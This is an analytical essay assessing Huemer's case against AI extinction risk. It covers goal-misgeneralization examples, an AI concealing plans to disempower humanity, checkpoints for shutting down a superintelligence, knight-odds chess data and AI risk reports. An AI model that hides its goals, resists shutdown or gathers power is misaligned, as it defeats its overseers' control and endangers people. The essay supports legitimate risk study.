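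Both men are right about ants. Builders destroy ant heaps without meaning any harm, and ants still live nearly everywhere because people build on only a small part of the land. To kill everyone the way builders kill ants, an AI would have to want nearly everything people live on. Some animals have already faced human projects on that scale. The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, is probably extinct because people used the river for fishing, electricity and shipping, although nobody set out to exterminate it.

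People might switch off an AI or build a rival to it, which would give it a reason to act against them. We have never had such a reason to act against ants, which can't switch us off. We are less tolerant of species that do threaten us, and many people would be glad if the mosquitoes that carry malaria went extinct.

The comparison between clever people and others is weaker still. People of every IQ have much the same emotions, grew up in somebody's care and depend on those around them. Yudkowsky has compared human beings to cars of the same make and model in different colors. If intelligence does make people less likely to harm others, it may do so by helping them act on sympathy they already have, which a machine might lack, or by giving them better options than crime.

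Huemer considers one objection to these comparisons fair. Human tribes have often killed or enslaved other tribes, and people routinely torture animals and then eat them. An AI modeled on human minds might therefore lose all respect for us once it became more powerful than us. Huemer replies that we should not model it on ourselves, or at least not on the average human. Designers could make it imitate the best people we know or, if they figure out the basis of emotions, make it love us.

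After this concession, Huemer can take little reassurance from the ants. Humans left the ants alone, but they also keep billions of chickens in miserable conditions because they want cheap meat and eggs, even though they don't hate chickens. How people treat weaker creatures seems to depend on what they want from them, so the question is what an AI would want. Engineers haven't followed Huemer's advice about models. They train language models on text by all sorts of people, good and bad. Schwitzgebel notes that further training rewards safe and helpful answers, but the patterns of human writing remain at the core of what these models do.

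### Whether designers can choose

Huemer writes that "if we figured out how to produce genuine desires," we would probably give AIs benevolent ones. This assumes that engineers would understand how they had produced the desires, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Thorstad collects examples of training that went wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A third learned to harvest trees where there were many of them, and in new places it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had cut down the forest. In the first case the researchers rewarded the wrong thing, while in the other two the agent learned a goal that matched what they wanted only in training conditions.

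Thorstad tells these stories as a skeptic. He says that nobody denies designers will make mistakes, but that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned and harmless. Extinction requires a much bigger mistake, and he finds that no known case comes close. Many of the known cases also involve very simple systems. Russell once imagined a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone on Earth tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it refused on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

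Thorstad's test offers some comfort, because an AI that understands what people mean by a request is less likely to carry it out with disastrous literalness, and Huemer's argument requires only that designers avoid enormous mistakes. But the test shows only that the model can give the right answer. It might not act on that answer when a goal is at stake, just as people who can explain why stealing is wrong sometimes steal.

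Huemer's hope that an AI might love us has some support. VanRullen discusses "alignment by consciousness", the idea that a conscious AI would be safer because it could feel empathy. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls computers without that capacity sociopaths. VanRullen adds that consciousness is not enough for empathy, and the way people treat chickens supports this. An agent without consciousness couldn't love anyone, so its designers would have to give it goals that protect people whether or not it cares about them. They would face the same difficulty as the researchers with the tomatoes.

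They would also have to find out whether they had succeeded. Thorstad acknowledges that this could be difficult, partly because an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be hard, but he thinks it may be hard to be confident of success before people release an AI and give it the chance to pursue its goals.

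## Could it succeed, and what does a small risk require?

Huemer thinks that even if the designers failed and a superintelligence wanted everyone dead, it would probably lose, because people would have given themselves too large an advantage at the start. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* supports this with two analogies, one about a prison and one about chess.

### The genius in the cell

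Huemer says intelligence isn't magic. His example is Kaczynski, who was said to have an IQ of 167. Huemer infers that he was much smarter than any of his guards, yet he was still in prison, and Huemer thinks Einstein or Newton would have done no better. A genius would beat a guard in a contest of wits on equal terms, but if the genius starts inside the cell and the guard outside, "the genius is never getting out."

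Kaczynski is an awkward example, though. He planted and mailed bombs from 1978 to 1995, and the FBI caught him only in 1996, after his brother recognized the ideas in a manifesto printed in the *Washington Post*. Being cleverer than most of the people looking for him probably helped him stay free for those 17 years. The guards had their advantage only because someone else had already caught him. Huemer's analogy works if a superintelligence starts out confined and nobody has a reason to release it.

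### A knight down

The chess example is easier to check. Huemer gives Carlsen no real chance against AlphaZero on even terms, but says Carlsen would win "every time" if AlphaZero had to play without one of its knights. He adds that a trillion times the processing power or a decade of extra training wouldn't help, because the program would lose even if it played perfectly. He says any chess player would confirm this.

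Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's published method, has since played many games with this handicap, which chess players call knight odds. In the table, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The time limit is the number of minutes each grandmaster had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after every move.

| Grandmaster | When | Time limit | Grandmaster's score | Leela's score |
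|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Several fast limits, mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 7 | 3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | By November 2024 | 15 min + 10 sec | 3 | 15 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 10 min + 5 sec at first, mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 min + 30 sec | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The scores for Navara and Liang are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and Lenderman's is in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, gave the other two scores in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Liang's starting time limit comes from Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

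Navara won comfortably, as Huemer would have predicted. Nine months later Liang, whose rating was almost the same, lost. In between, the developers had replaced a network trained for normal chess with one trained specially for playing a piece down. So extra training of the right kind did matter, which Huemer had denied. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 with an extra knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, which is worth more, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

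Grandmasters do much better when they have time to think. Liang lost six of his ten games at three minutes and none of the other four. Benjamin, a former US champion past his peak, narrowly won his match with an hour a game, while Leela took between one and two seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games at knight odds, a player with an international rating of about 2600 would break even. Carlsen's rating was about 2850 when Huemer wrote. The standard formula for a gap of 250 points gives:

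Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−250/400)) ≈ 0.81

Carlsen would therefore take about 81 percent of the points, enough to win a match easily even with draws and some losses. Caruana's result suggests that Carlsen would lose at three minutes a game. The formula may overestimate his score even in slow games, because Leela performed better against stronger opponents when it played at rook odds in Jerusalem.

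Huemer is right that a side missing a knight loses if both sides play perfectly. But Carlsen doesn't play perfectly, and Leela can win without a serious blunder from him by keeping the position complicated until small errors add up. In Jerusalem, players from club level to international master faced Leela with an extra rook and 90 minutes each. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In each of its losses, the opponent's accuracy was at least 97 percent, on a scale that compares a player's moves with those of a strong chess program.

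Humans can still beat a chess engine if its handicap is large enough. Kaufman says that with an extra queen, the best players can come out ahead once they have slightly more than a minute each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes closer matches, in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight. At three minutes plus a second a move, Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, but no other grandmaster who tried came close to breaking even.

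Huemer's principle still holds, but he misjudged how big a head start is enough, as would most of the chess players he told us to ask. They know better now because handicapped versions of Leela have played more than a million games. Nobody can run that many trials against a superintelligence to find out how big a head start we would need.

### Keeping the advantage

The handicap in chess is also fixed. AlphaZero can't get its knight back, and Carlsen gains nothing by returning it. But people do gain by giving an AI more access and resources. An assistant that can read a company's mail, run its software and spend its money is worth more than one that only answers questions. A prison has no such reason to give an inmate the keys. Each decision to grant access may be sensible on its own, but together they could eliminate the head start Huemer is counting on.

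Companies are already doing this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own operations. People can also give access by accident. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, a mistake in setting up the tests connected Claude models to the internet.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) disputes the claim that people won't cede much power to machines. He points out that we already let guided missiles make fatal decisions, and that trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were dead. Given these examples, Huemer seems optimistic in saying that we probably won't cede much power, although each of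 those machines did one narrow job and could not take on others by itself. Nielsen also doubts that we could just turn a superintelligence off. Facebook and X would be hard to turn off even if they did more harm than good, because so many people and powerful interests depend on them.

Huemer's argument resembles Checkpoints for Intervention, an argument that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) put together from the popular press in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it obtain terrible weapons and fail to shut it down. They could intervene at any of these points. "Don't build one" is the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer.

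Swoboda and colleagues expect little from checkpoints after the machine is built. The machine would by definition plan and persuade better than we do, so it would prepare for our attempts to stop it. They think deciding whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but they doubt that developers would recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to hold back. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

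Huemer relies mostly on the later checkpoints, which they trust least. Their reply is a little hasty, because Huemer grants that the machine would outthink us but says this may not be enough for it to succeed. The queen-odds games support him. But the Checkpoints argument concludes only that people can prevent disaster, and Huemer needs to show that they will. He says they "probably" will but gives no reason.

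The best evidence about today's systems only partly supports Huemer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report treats misalignment separately from the dangers of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons.

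METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Huemer's terms, people are ahead because the opponent can't yet play well, and nobody has shown that they would stay ahead of a strong one. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low therefore weakens as models improve, whereas a head start that worked against any intelligence would keep working.

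### The other side of the ledger

Huemer accepts that even a small chance of extinction justifies effort to prevent it. But he doesn't think we should stop building AI, because it might also help us defend against asteroids or cure a global pandemic. He thinks advanced AI is more likely to save the species than to end it, so it makes sense to keep building it while working to make it safer.

How small the risk has to be depends on how much of the other danger AI removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that causes other than AI carry a 2 percent risk of extinction over the next century, and that AI would remove a quarter of it. The other causes then carry 1.5 percent. If AI's own risk is *a*, and the risks are independent, the total is:

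P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − *a*)

This is below 2 percent only if *a* is below about 0.5 percent. If the AI risk is 1 percent, the total is 2.5 percent. If it is 5 percent, the lowest figure that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne thought reasonable for their broader kind of destruction, the total is 6.4 percent. Under these assumptions, even a 1 percent risk, which most people would call small, would mean that AI lowers humanity's chance of survival.

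Huemer's examples make reducing the other risks look easier than it is. Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from AI at one in ten. Over the same century, he put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million, from natural pandemics at about one in ten thousand, and from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. AI might help stop an engineered pandemic, but it might also help someone start one. If AI raised the other risks by a quarter instead of lowering them, the total in the example would be 2.5 percent before AI added any risk of its own.

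People could also build a superintelligence later. Waiting may be safer even if building one now is safer than never building one. If AI's own risk is 0.4 percent and the other invented figures stay the same, AI passes Huemer's test and brings the total risk down to about 1.9 percent. Waiting ten years would mean going without AI's protection for a tenth of the century, which would add about 0.05 percentage points. But if safety researchers used those years to halve AI's own risk to 0.2 percent, the total would fall to about 1.75 percent.

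A particular delay might achieve less than hoped, because researchers might make little progress without more advanced systems to study, or because only the careful companies would wait and a careless one could build superintelligence first. Huemer would need one of these reasons to get from "AI will probably do more good than harm" to "it makes sense to continue."

Huemer's own earlier work gives a reason to take even small risks of extinction seriously. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) supposes that the species could last another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That comes to 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He complains there that people laugh at risks of that size. By the same arithmetic, the 0.15 percentage points gained by waiting in the example amount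 to about 150 billion expected lives, many times the number of people now alive. Someone who gives future people less weight will care more about how a delay would harm the living, for example by bringing cures ten years late, but Huemer can't easily take that position on the view he held in 2020.

### "Human alignment"

Huemer ends his essay by saying that the biggest problem "isn't AI alignment but human alignment." He says we are lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, because if a cheap and widely available technology could wipe out the species, somebody would use it on purpose. Very few people are evil or crazy enough to do that, but we know they exist, whereas we don't know that about killer computers. So even if we build a superintelligence with plenty of safety features, we still have to stop people from disabling them.

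Huemer links to an earlier post on AI and existential risk for this view, which he had already argued for in full in *The Case for Tyranny*. He argues there that advancing technology lets people produce larger effects at lower cost, and that nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If that continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and "the next day, the species will be destroyed." A reader suggested changing human nature, perhaps genetically, so that nobody would think of doing this. Huemer replied that evolution and culture already make suicide and murder rare, but can't make them rare enough if 8 billion people can each kill everyone. Even if only one person in 100 million were willing, that would be 80 people.

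The extrapolation is the weak step in Huemer's argument, because dangerous technologies don't necessarily become cheap. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapon, still only states can build one. Huemer's other example is that ISIS would kill every Jew in the world if it could, but ISIS wants to destroy its enemies and survive. Nielsen gives a closer example, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens of people. Even they expected to survive as part of a chosen few, but a plan to kill nearly everyone is hardly less alarming than a plan to kill everyone.

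Nielsen picks up where Huemer leaves off, asking whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, a superintelligence could find it centuries sooner than we would, and could supply the competence that most would-be destroyers have lacked. For Nielsen, the fundamental issue is therefore how much destructive power the machine puts into the world, whoever uses it, rather than whether the machine has escaped human control.

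Huemer and Nielsen agree that malicious people are dangerous, but Huemer treats them as a bigger threat than AI, as if the two were separate. On Nielsen's account, superintelligence would make these people so dangerous, and it could do this while obeying every instruction. Huemer's point about humans' starting advantages doesn't rule this out, because some of the people with those advantages would be malicious.

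They also disagree about safety research. Huemer welcomes it, but Nielsen fears that much alignment work makes matters worse, because well-behaved systems sell better and so bring superintelligence closer. He cites the training method that made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market and, he thinks, helped start the race that followed. An aligned AI could refuse to help anyone develop a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen answers that armies, criminals and idealists would make versions that don't refuse. He admits that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and he expects this to work for a while, but he worries that technology will eventually develop faster than the institutions that control it.

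Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, which they call Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, bad judgment and malice. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we needn't spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues object that we may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also point out that if every mistake counts as frailty, the claim that frailty is to blame becomes trivially true.

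Huemer shares the argument's starting point but not its conclusion. His claim isn't trivial, because it is specifically about malice and madness, and he wants researchers to work on dangerous machines as well as dangerous people. He is also much more pessimistic than the argument requires, since he doubts that anyone can cure the failing he describes. His 2020 essay considers tight control of the most dangerous technologies, but we may not foresee all of them. It also considers building defenses, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. That leaves constant surveillance of everyone, including government officials, which is a grim prospect for a critic of state authority like Huemer. He left the last place on his list of options blank and asked readers to fill it in.
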